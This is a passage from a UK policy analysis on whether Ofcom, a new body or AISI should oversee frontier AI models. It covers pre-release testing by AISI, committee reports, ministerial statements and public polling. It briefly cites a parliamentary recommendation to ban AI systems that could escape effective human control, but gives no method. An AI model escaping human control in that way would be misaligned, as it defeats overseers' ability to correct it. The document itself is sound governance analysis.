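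An enforcer could hire security companies for particular tests, take staff on secondment from AISI or universities, or require a developer to pay for an independent report. These arrangements work best for a defined job, such as building a range or repeating a test. But a security company may want contracts from the developers it tests, and an academic may lack the clearance to see dangerous results. Outside experts may also be busy when a decision is urgent, as the Building Safety Regulator found.

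Ofcom and AISI already exchange knowledge on shared interests, but only informally. Parliament would have to make this a legal duty before Ofcom could rely on AISI's help when deciding whether a model can be released.

The enforcer would still need some specialists of its own to judge the advice it received, which civil servants call being an "intelligent customer". A small permanent team could do this, perhaps 10 or 20 people covering cyber security, biology, evaluation methods and the behaviour of AI agents. Some should have run frontier evaluations themselves. Ofcom could fill part of the team from its current staff and would have to recruit the rest.

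### How the split model would work

Under the split model, each release might go through the following steps.

1. The developer tells the enforcer that it plans to release a model. It gives AISI one version with safeguards and one without.
2. AISI tests both. It sends the enforcer and the developer a report on what it tried, what happened and how certain it is.
3. The developer replies, for example with evidence that its safeguards would stop an ordinary user from repeating the attack.
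4. The enforcer compares the evidence with risk limits that the government has already set. It then allows the release, attaches conditions or orders a delay.
5. After the release, AISI tests the model again and the enforcer checks that the developer is keeping to the conditions.

The timing of GPT-6.2 Astra's release shows how fast this would have to be. AISI tested an early version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model around 18 November. An enforcer that waited for the tests to finish would have had about five days for steps 3 and 4. That is too little time to start deciding how much hacking ability is acceptable, so the government would need to have set the limits beforehand, and the developer would probably have to give AISI the model earlier.

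AISI's result would not have settled the decision either. OpenAI had given the model "Critical", its highest rating for cyber capability, and AISI agreed that the evidence supported this. The Zero Energy test did not examine the remaining issue, whether the safeguards on the public version were strong enough. An enforcer would have needed to test those separately and then judge how much risk to accept. In practice, the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the published results by urging organisations to reassess their own defences.

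AISI and the enforcer would sometimes disagree. For example, AISI might advise a delay while the enforcer thought the developer's new safeguards were sufficient. The enforcer should make the final decision, because it would have to defend that decision on appeal. But Parliament could require it to give AISI and a parliamentary committee written reasons whenever it rejected AISI's advice. This would make inconvenient warnings harder to overlook without giving a body inside the Cabinet Office a veto over an independent regulator.

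A dispute about facts needs another procedure. If the developer said that AISI had misconfigured the test, the enforcer could order a repeat within a fixed number of days, with an outside expert watching. If the dispute was about how much risk society should tolerate, the enforcer would have to apply the government's limits, because neither AISI nor the expert would have any special authority on that question. The developer could appeal against the final order to a tribunal, where AISI's scientists might have to give evidence and answer questions from the developer's lawyers, which most of them have not done before.

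### Whether AISI should have enforcement powers

Parliament could avoid these handovers by giving the powers to AISI. The policy researcher Jakob Mökander and co-authors argued against this in 2024 because they thought enforcement would harm AISI's cooperation with developers. A company that shares a model voluntarily can also explain how it works, admit that a safeguard is weak and ask for help. It would have less reason to do so if AISI could fine it.

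Ministers describe AISI's relationships with developers in similar terms. In a June 2026 exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said AISI has early access because developers respect it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a written answer from March in which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that close collaboration lets AISI and developers share information, and that AISI's tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities in models. Ministers have an interest in praising an arrangement that needs no legislation, but developers have a practical reason to welcome testers who find vulnerabilities before criminals do.

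The argument would be less persuasive if developers expected AISI to pass its findings to an enforcer anyway. Under the split model, a developer that admitted a weakness to AISI might receive an order from Ofcom days later, so it would have much the same reason for caution as if AISI issued the order itself. Separating the two bodies protects candour only if the law also restricts what AISI passes on. The law could, for example, require AISI to report formal test results and serious dangers but let it keep the details of joint research confidential. With that restriction, however, the enforcer might not hear about an early sign of trouble.

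The objection to Mökander and co-authors is that cooperation is worth little if it can stop at any time, and events in 2026 lent this some support. According to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, but had reversed the request by 11 October. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. The next day, Narayan told MPs that Britain had spent several weeks working to keep its access, which supports the main point of the story.

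AISI's good relations with the companies could not protect it from that request, because the objection came from the companies' own government. AISI regained access quickly, and within five weeks it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Persuasion therefore worked, but for several weeks Britain could not be sure of seeing the most capable American models before they went on sale. If a dangerous model had been released in that period, AISI might have missed it.

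With a legal duty in place, a company with customers in Britain could have told Washington that it had to obey British law. But if the US government had turned its request into an order, the company would have faced two contradictory legal duties and might have delayed its British launch. The model would still have been available elsewhere, including to people who wanted to attack British networks. The episode is therefore good evidence that voluntary access is fragile, but weaker evidence that a British statute would make it secure.

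It also helps little in choosing between Ofcom and a new regulator, since American pressure could have affected either. But it suggests that AISI should keep its relationships with the companies and with its American counterparts even after Parliament creates a right of access. A minister, in another parliamentary exchange recorded by Westminster Brief in May, called AISI one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies. Britain would lose something valuable if a new law turned all AISI's conversations with them into legal negotiations.

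Keeping enforcement outside AISI seems safer, mainly because it allows both voluntary and compelled access to models. AISI could continue to work with willing developers, and the enforcer could use its powers against any that refused. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Giving AISI the power to fine developers would make it harder to keep the trust it needs from them.

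### Where a new body would find its staff

A new regulator would face the same shortage of specialists as Ofcom, because both would recruit from AISI, the AI companies, universities and security firms. Suppose the new regulator needed 40 people with experience of testing models and hired half of them from AISI. If AISI had 100 technical staff, it would lose a fifth of them, which would weaken the institute that was supposed to advise the regulator.

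AISI has grown rapidly even though it pays far less than AI companies, which is a reason for some optimism about recruitment. People joined for the mission, access to unreleased models and the chance to work with other good researchers. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain has top AI talent in industry and universities, so the pool of potential recruits extends beyond people already working for the government.

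A new regulator with a clear purpose might attract some technical staff more easily than Ofcom, where they would be a small group in an organisation that also regulates letters and radio. However, many researchers find a regulator's work less attractive than AISI's, because they would spend more time checking documents and preparing for appeals, and might not be able to publish what they found. Ofcom could offer them a permanent team of technologists to work with, and other jobs if they tired of frontier AI.

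The government's new spending will make recruitment harder for other employers, including any enforcer created in the next few years. AISI will presumably use part of its additional £120 million to hire, and the same budget package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will need biologists who understand AI.

Reorganisation also disrupts the work of existing staff. When the government abolished AISI's parent department in July, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that any new organisation takes 12 months to get going, which he equated with three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly. He asked for reassurance that AISI would maintain its momentum. His warning was about a government department, but moving AISI's staff into a new regulator could interrupt their work in the same way. The split model avoids this disruption, provided the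 enforcer does not recruit too many of AISI's staff.

### How much headcounts reveal

Headcount is a poor measure of technical competence. Ofcom had about 50 experts in data science and machine learning in 2023, and about 60 in AI by 2025. It may have hired about ten more people, or changed whom it counted. Neither figure shows how many of them could find a flaw in a cyber evaluation. AISI's total of more than 100 technical staff is similarly limited, because it combines people who test models with those who do other research.

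Headcount is still a useful measure when it is very low. A regulator with no specialists in model evaluation cannot supervise frontier developers, however good its lawyers are, and a team of two would stop functioning if one of them resigned. Above a basic minimum, it is more useful to know how long the specialists stay and whether the regulator has ever changed a developer's mind with evidence.

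Ministers could test the candidates before choosing one. They could give specialists from Ofcom, the CMA and a proposed new team an AISI report with its list of limitations removed. They could then ask what was wrong with the test, what the specialists would want to rerun and whether they would let the model go on sale. A team that noticed that the test had no human defenders and asked about the safeguards would have shown more relevant expertise than a much larger team that did not.

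## What regulators, committees, researchers and the public have said

Most people who have spoken publicly about British AI regulation have a stake in the outcome. Regulators could gain or lose work, companies would have to follow the rules, and ministers would have to find parliamentary time. Their statements are therefore better evidence of what each would support or resist than of what would work.

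### Two early rejections of a new regulator

In February 2020, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office, decided against a single AI regulator because it would overlap with existing regulators. IT Pro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* quotes the committee's chair as saying that all regulators must adapt to the challenges AI poses in their sectors. But the committee doubted they could manage without guidance from a central body. According to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*, the committee wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory unit, to provide that guidance and supported plans to make the centre independent by law.

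The committee had no regulatory powers to defend, so its view was more disinterested than most. However, it was studying how public bodies used AI, nearly three years before ChatGPT's release, and its reasoning did not concern companies that develop frontier models. The government followed the part of its advice that needed no legislation, but never gave the centre its legal independence.

The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 also relied on existing regulators. It gave them five principles to apply, including safety, fairness and accountability, but did not put them into law. Officials in central government would monitor risks and look for gaps in regulation. Ministers argued that a new regulator covering every sector would conflict with the work of existing ones and cause confusion. This objection is strong against a regulator for all uses of AI, but much weaker against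 one that supervises a dozen developers.

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's 2024 response to the consultation, kept this approach but examined the case for new duties on developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes the conditions under which ministers would legislate. Existing safeguards would have to be inadequate, and the government would have to have found a targeted remedy, doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures, and conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. The conditions do not specify who should enforce a new law.

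### What regulators said about their readiness in 2023

In October 2023 Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Ofcom's Dame Melanie Dawes whether the regulator felt equipped to regulate AI. "The short answer is yes", she replied (*Governance of artificial intelligence*, 2023). She was talking about AI in the industries Ofcom already regulated. She added that regulators might need new functions, and that Ofcom would need more money if the government asked it to do more on AI.

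Clark followed up by asking about deepfakes. Ofcom could act if a broadcaster aired one, but it had no general power over those made by members of the public. Dawes said Parliament should decide whether to change that. She also preferred to regulate services and their outcomes "rather than to regulate the technology itself". Her "yes" is therefore poor support for giving Ofcom oversight of frontier AI, because a frontier AI regulator would have to regulate the technology.

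Other regulators were just as confident about their own remits. John Edwards, the information commissioner, told the same hearing that recent developments had not opened a gap in the regulation of personal data. Jessica Rusu of the Financial Conduct Authority was "quite confident" in its existing tools. But in January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the government, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England were "not doing enough" about the risks of AI in finance, according to BLG's *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That finding is a reason not to treat a regulator's confidence as proof of its readiness, though it does not concern Ofcom.

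Kate Jones, chief executive of the DRCF, did not want the forum to become an "AI super-regulator". She also thought a separate AI body would have difficulty fitting in with regulators that already dealt with AI. Clark called this a Catch-22. The government was relying on dozens of regulators to act coherently, but the main forum for coordinating them had four members and admitted others only by agreement.

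Edwards argued for extending an existing regulator's remit in a different field, the oversight of biometrics and surveillance cameras. A bill then before Parliament would have abolished the separate commissioner for that field, and Edwards expected the ICO to take on the work. He thought keeping the work separate was stranger than giving it to a regulator that already covered all personal data, and he promised to ring-fence the resources for it. He also admitted that any resources the ICO used in one area were unavailable for another. The bill fell at the 2024 election, so the ICO never had to ring-fence the resources.

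### The best case for existing regulators

In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), two witnesses from outside the regulators made the fullest case for using them. They were Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association with about 1,000 members.

Ostmann argued that the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, comparing a language model that writes poetry with one that recommends medical treatment. In this view, a health regulator is well placed to design any new rule on treatment because it already knows what can go wrong, which rules apply and where they fall short. Ostmann added that the CMA and the ICO already work across the economy, so Parliament did not need a new body merely to get a cross-sector view.

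Holden accepted that this approach would fail without money and coordination. Britain had more than 95 regulators, and some had hardly thought about AI. If each defined "high risk" differently, companies would face contradictory demands. She wanted a well-funded central function to give regulators a common definition and help them apply the government's principles. She also wanted it to be independent of ministers and report almost directly to Parliament, so the industry's case for existing regulators included something close to a new public body.

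Many of techUK's members would have to obey any new rules, so they had an interest in familiar regulators and light duties. The Turing Institute worked closely with regulators and helped run a government-backed project on AI standards. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and Stephen Almond of the ICO made a similar one to the Communications and Digital Committee a month later, saying Parliament should look for particular gaps, such as copyright, and close them without reinventing the whole system.

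In the main reply at the October hearing, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, agreed that regulating AI close to its use had many advantages. But he said that developers make decisions that create risks for everyone who later builds on their models, and that very few regulators had the power to examine those decisions. He wanted somebody to have that power, but said the institute had not reached a firm conclusion about who it should be.

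His reply shows that the usual case for existing regulators does not extend to giving one of them oversight of frontier AI. Ostmann, Holden and Almond defended sector regulators' control over uses of AI, but none of them proposed that Ofcom or the CMA should test frontier models or stop their release. Dawes came closest when she said that existing regulators had capacities the government could expand and that Ofcom had a good record of taking on new work.

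A supporter of the extension option could combine these points by proposing that Parliament give one existing regulator a specific new duty over developers, fund it, and leave the other regulators in charge of uses. That would close the gap Birtwistle identified while reusing the regulator's lawyers, investigators and procedures. The proposal is reasonable, but its supporters cannot claim that the industry or the regulators have already endorsed it.

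### Ofcom's answer in February 2026

At the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti put to three regulators the case for a specialised body. She said that medicines do great good and employ many people, yet no developed country would go without a medicines regulator.

Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said that whether AI needs its own regulator depends on what it most resembles. If it is like electricity, which has countless uses, regulators should deal with its effects in their own sectors, but if it is more like a medicine, it may need its own regulator. He did not choose between the two. If the government created a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise, and someone would have to decide who handled borderline cases such as therapy chatbots.

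Ofcom was protecting its existing work and did not ask for the leading role, though it had an obvious chance to. This suggests that it did not want responsibility for frontier models. But regulators usually avoid lobbying publicly for powers that ministers have not offered them, so this does not show that Ofcom would refuse the work or do it badly.

Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, thought the government should first fund existing regulators properly and help them work together. Her commission's budget had been stuck at £17.1 million since 2012. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but her answer also raises a problem that supporters of a new regulator seldom discuss, which is that it might compete for money with bodies already short of it.

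### Proposals from researchers, campaigners and peers

The think tanks and campaign groups disagree most about AISI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (Jakob Mökander and co-authors, 2024) recommends making AISI an independent technical body outside any department, with no regulatory powers. AISI would develop the science of testing, promote international standards and support outside assessments of developers' safety practices. The institute accepted that Britain might eventually need a new regulator, but wanted the first AI bill to be narrow. It has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells computing power to AI companies.

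ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes instead to make AISI the regulator, with the authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models, even though developers might then cooperate less. The plan would have placed the "independent" regulator under the technology department, which no longer exists. Parliament would have to decide where else to place AISI and how far ministers could direct it.

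Researchers linked to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how governments should respond to advanced AI, want a separate regulator for frontier developers and would leave AISI as an adviser. One of them, Ritchie, defends the plan in more detail in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an essay anticipating a government led by Andy Burnham. Ritchie would begin by enforcing promises that most frontier companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They agreed to identify and manage serious risks, including by testing models before deployment, and to be open with governments about how they did it.

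Ritchie argues that regulating the model can reduce the burden on everyone else. A government that wants models to resist attempts to bypass their safeguards can impose that requirement once, on a few developers, or thousands of times, on the businesses that use their models. He points out that carmakers have to fit seatbelts, while drivers have to follow the rules of the road. In response to concerns about AISI's relations with developers, he proposes strict limits on what AISI could share with the regulator. He thinks the problem is manageable because AISI already keeps companies' confidential information from Ofcom and the CMA.

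Ritchie makes good arguments for regulating models, but nearly all of them would apply equally if Ofcom were the regulator, and he does not compare Ofcom with a new body. Only his political argument depends on creating a new body, which he thinks would show voters that the government was willing to stand up for them. He writes as a Labour supporter who wants the party to win the next election, and a new body could send voters that message without regulating effectively.

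Lord Holmes makes a different argument for his proposed AI Authority. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, he writes that having many regulators that know their own sectors but lack experience of AI looks, in practice, like "no competent regulator at all". At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Holmes's criticism is fair where responsibility is scattered, but choosing one existing regulator to oversee frontier developers would also address it.

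Lord Harper, a Conservative, opposed a single AI regulator in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026. He said existing regulators should adopt a set of principles and balance them against their duties to support growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He acknowledged that he was defending the policy of a government he had served in. He also praised AISI, so his preferred system included a specialised public body, though one without powers.

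In September the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy, called for a watchdog with the power to block AI deployments and require audits. MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026) reports that the group wants the watchdog to be independent of government and industry, and accountable to Parliament. The group was concerned with AI in general, including its use by public bodies, so its watchdog would have a much wider remit than a frontier regulator.

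### The Human Rights Committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after a 14-month inquiry. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions with academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and the AI minister. Its adviser was Professor Karen Yeung, a specialist in law and technology at the University of Birmingham. Baroness Chakrabarti had said in February that a large volume of the evidence favoured an AI-specific regulator or oversight body.

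The Joint Committee on Human Rights agreed with that evidence. It wants an AI bill that puts heavier duties on riskier systems, and a single independent oversight body created by statute. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) says the body should monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing. The body would also be the central place to raise concerns about AI. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee wants high-risk systems to need approval before anyone supplies or uses them, and that the regulator would be able to take systems off the market.

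The committee's concerns ranged from police use of facial recognition to employers' monitoring of staff. It also recommended banning the development of very powerful AI systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including those that could escape effective human control. The organisation enforcing the ban would need frontier testers to judge whether a model could escape that control, and it might also handle complaints about software that screens job applicants.

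A new body with such a wide remit could focus on more visible harms and neglect rare catastrophes, just as Ofcom might. The report therefore offers strong support for a new AI regulator but much weaker support for one that specialises in frontier AI.

The committee says it wants a new body because of gaps and fragmentation. It examined existing regulators' resources and technical expertise, and heard from three of them in person. In its summary, the committee does not compare a new body with a wider remit for Ofcom or the ICO, so it is unclear whether it considered and rejected that option. The committee's announcement also leaves open whether AISI would join the new body, advise it or carry on as before.

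### Guardrails for growth

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee worked much faster. It held its first hearing on 13 October 2026, approved *Guardrails for growth* on 10 November and published it eight days later. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing, where former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials.

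The company witnesses and former employees knew more about frontier development than most witnesses to the human rights committee. Neither group was neutral, because the companies had products to defend and the former employees had left after disagreeing with their employers. Hearing both on the same day let MPs compare their accounts, though neither group had special knowledge of how British regulators work.

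The committee found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Six closely match the six oversight tasks, including access to models and the power to stop a deployment. The other four concern a definition of acceptable risk, stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, liability and redress for victims, and protection for whistleblowers.

The lack of a dedicated AI regulator is not among the ten. The committee asks for targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. In its summary, it does not name the body that should hold the new powers or compare Ofcom with a new regulator. It wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent that AISI's work depends on. That is a reason for caution about giving AISI powers to punish companies, but it is compatible with a separate enforcer, whether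 an existing regulator or a new one.

In their reports, both committees say that voluntary arrangements are inadequate and that Parliament should legislate. Only the human rights committee clearly supports a new regulator, though one with a very broad remit. The business committee makes the more relevant case for powers over frontier models, but either Ofcom or a new body could fill the gaps it lists.

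### The government's changing position

Sir Keir Starmer's government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. In January 2025 it agreed with the Commons science committee that AI-specific legislation was necessary and promised to publish its proposals for consultation shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), but it never introduced a bill.

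By February 2026 ministers were again emphasising the role of existing regulators. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended that approach, in which AISI complements the regulators' work. In July the government abolished the technology department, which had been preparing the legislation. This did not settle who should regulate frontier AI, but any bill would now need a new sponsor in government.

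In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the business committee that the government was examining how "our existing institutions and regulatory framework" needed to respond, and was keeping every kind of intervention under consideration. The wording leans slightly towards existing bodies but does not amount to a decision. Ministers often use such wording when they have not agreed on an option.

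Andy Burnham, now prime minister, called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement. Waiting for one would give ministers time to prepare a regulator in shadow form, but they have announced no plan to do so.

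On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, who as business secretary had appointed Doug Gurr to chair the CMA, argued that a UK law could leave the country without access to AI models. The risk is real, because a developer can leave Britain out of a launch more easily than it can redesign a model. Ministers also have a reason to stress it, since they want businesses and public services to adopt AI quickly.

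In the Centre for the Governance of AI's figures, the EU's share of delayed releases was only four percentage points above Britain's, which suggests that a law could have a modest effect. The EU has many other digital rules, so its AI Act may explain only part of the difference. But a small average difference can still include the loss of one especially useful model, and a British power to stop releases might worry developers more than the EU's rules do.

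### Arguments that apply to any regulator

Reynolds's argument does not help Parliament choose between Ofcom and a new body. A developer deciding whether to launch in Britain would care about the tests, the delay and the possible penalties. It would have little reason to accept a three-month wait from Ofcom but withdraw over the same wait from a new AI regulator. The choice of regulator would matter only if it affected those things, for instance if one had enough specialists to finish its tests sooner.

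Burnham's preference for international principles is also about timing, as is the argument that British rules would have little force against American and Chinese companies. An international agreement might specify what Britain should test for or which incidents it should report, but it would probably leave each country to choose its own enforcer.

Dawes and the CMA's Will Hayter warned in 2023 that heavy regulation can favour large companies, because they can afford to comply. This risk applies as much to a new regulator as to an existing one, and is a reason to limit the law to the most capable models and keep the paperwork short.

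Ritchie's argument about sovereignty supports regulation but doesn't favour a particular regulator. He objects that American executives decided who could use Anthropic's Mythos model, while the British government had no formal say. Ofcom, the CMA or a new body could have given Britain that say if Parliament had provided the powers.

Ritchie also responds to the claim that Britain needs unrestricted access to the best models to defend itself. That claim is strongest where defence is easier than attack. But he argues that making a dangerous virus is easier than stopping one, so access to the model that helped create it might offer little protection. His argument is about how strict the law should be, and applies equally whether or not Ofcom enforces it.

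The arguments that favour one option over another are narrower. They include the 2020 committee's concern about overlap, Breeze's request for delegation, Stephenson's plea to fund existing bodies first and Ritchie's hope that a new institution would earn public trust. Most are about regulating AI in general, so how much weight they carry depends on how broad a remit Parliament gives the regulator.

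### What the public wants

Polls show that large majorities support regulating AI. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in March 2025, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. 88% thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm.

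Ritchie cites several other polls. The table gives the questions as he describes them, which may differ from the wording that respondents saw.

| Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Whether the government should regulate AI | 78% in favour |
| December 2025 | A new independent AI regulator | 89% in favour |
| 2026 | Stronger laws to make AI safe and secure | 85% in favour |
| Recent, no date given | Net favourability of independent regulators | +26 |
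| Recent, no date given | Net favourability of AI technology companies | −24 |

A poll found that support for stronger laws crosses party lines. Among the 16% of respondents who were most hopeful about AI, 79% also wanted stronger laws. Such agreement is unusual, but respondents didn't have to give anything up by expressing support. The majority might be smaller if the question mentioned higher prices or later access to new models.

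The 89% figure appears to be the best evidence of public support for a new body, but Ritchie and Holmes word the finding differently. Ritchie says people wanted a "new independent AI regulator". *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) cites 89% support in Ada Lovelace Institute research from 2025 for "an independent regulator", without the word "new". Ofcom is an independent regulator, so someone who agreed with Holmes's wording could be content with the extension option. Both men favour a new statutory body and use the figure to support it.

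The favourability ratings are just as ambiguous. They suggest that people would trust a regulator more than the companies to judge whether a model was safe. That could help either Ofcom or a new body, since both could be called independent regulators. People who like independent regulators in general may also feel differently about Ofcom after its disputes over online safety.

As Ritchie and Holmes describe them, none of these polls asked people to choose between giving the work to an existing regulator and creating a new one. A pollster who asked that would first have to explain what Ofcom and AISI do, and the explanation could easily influence the answer.
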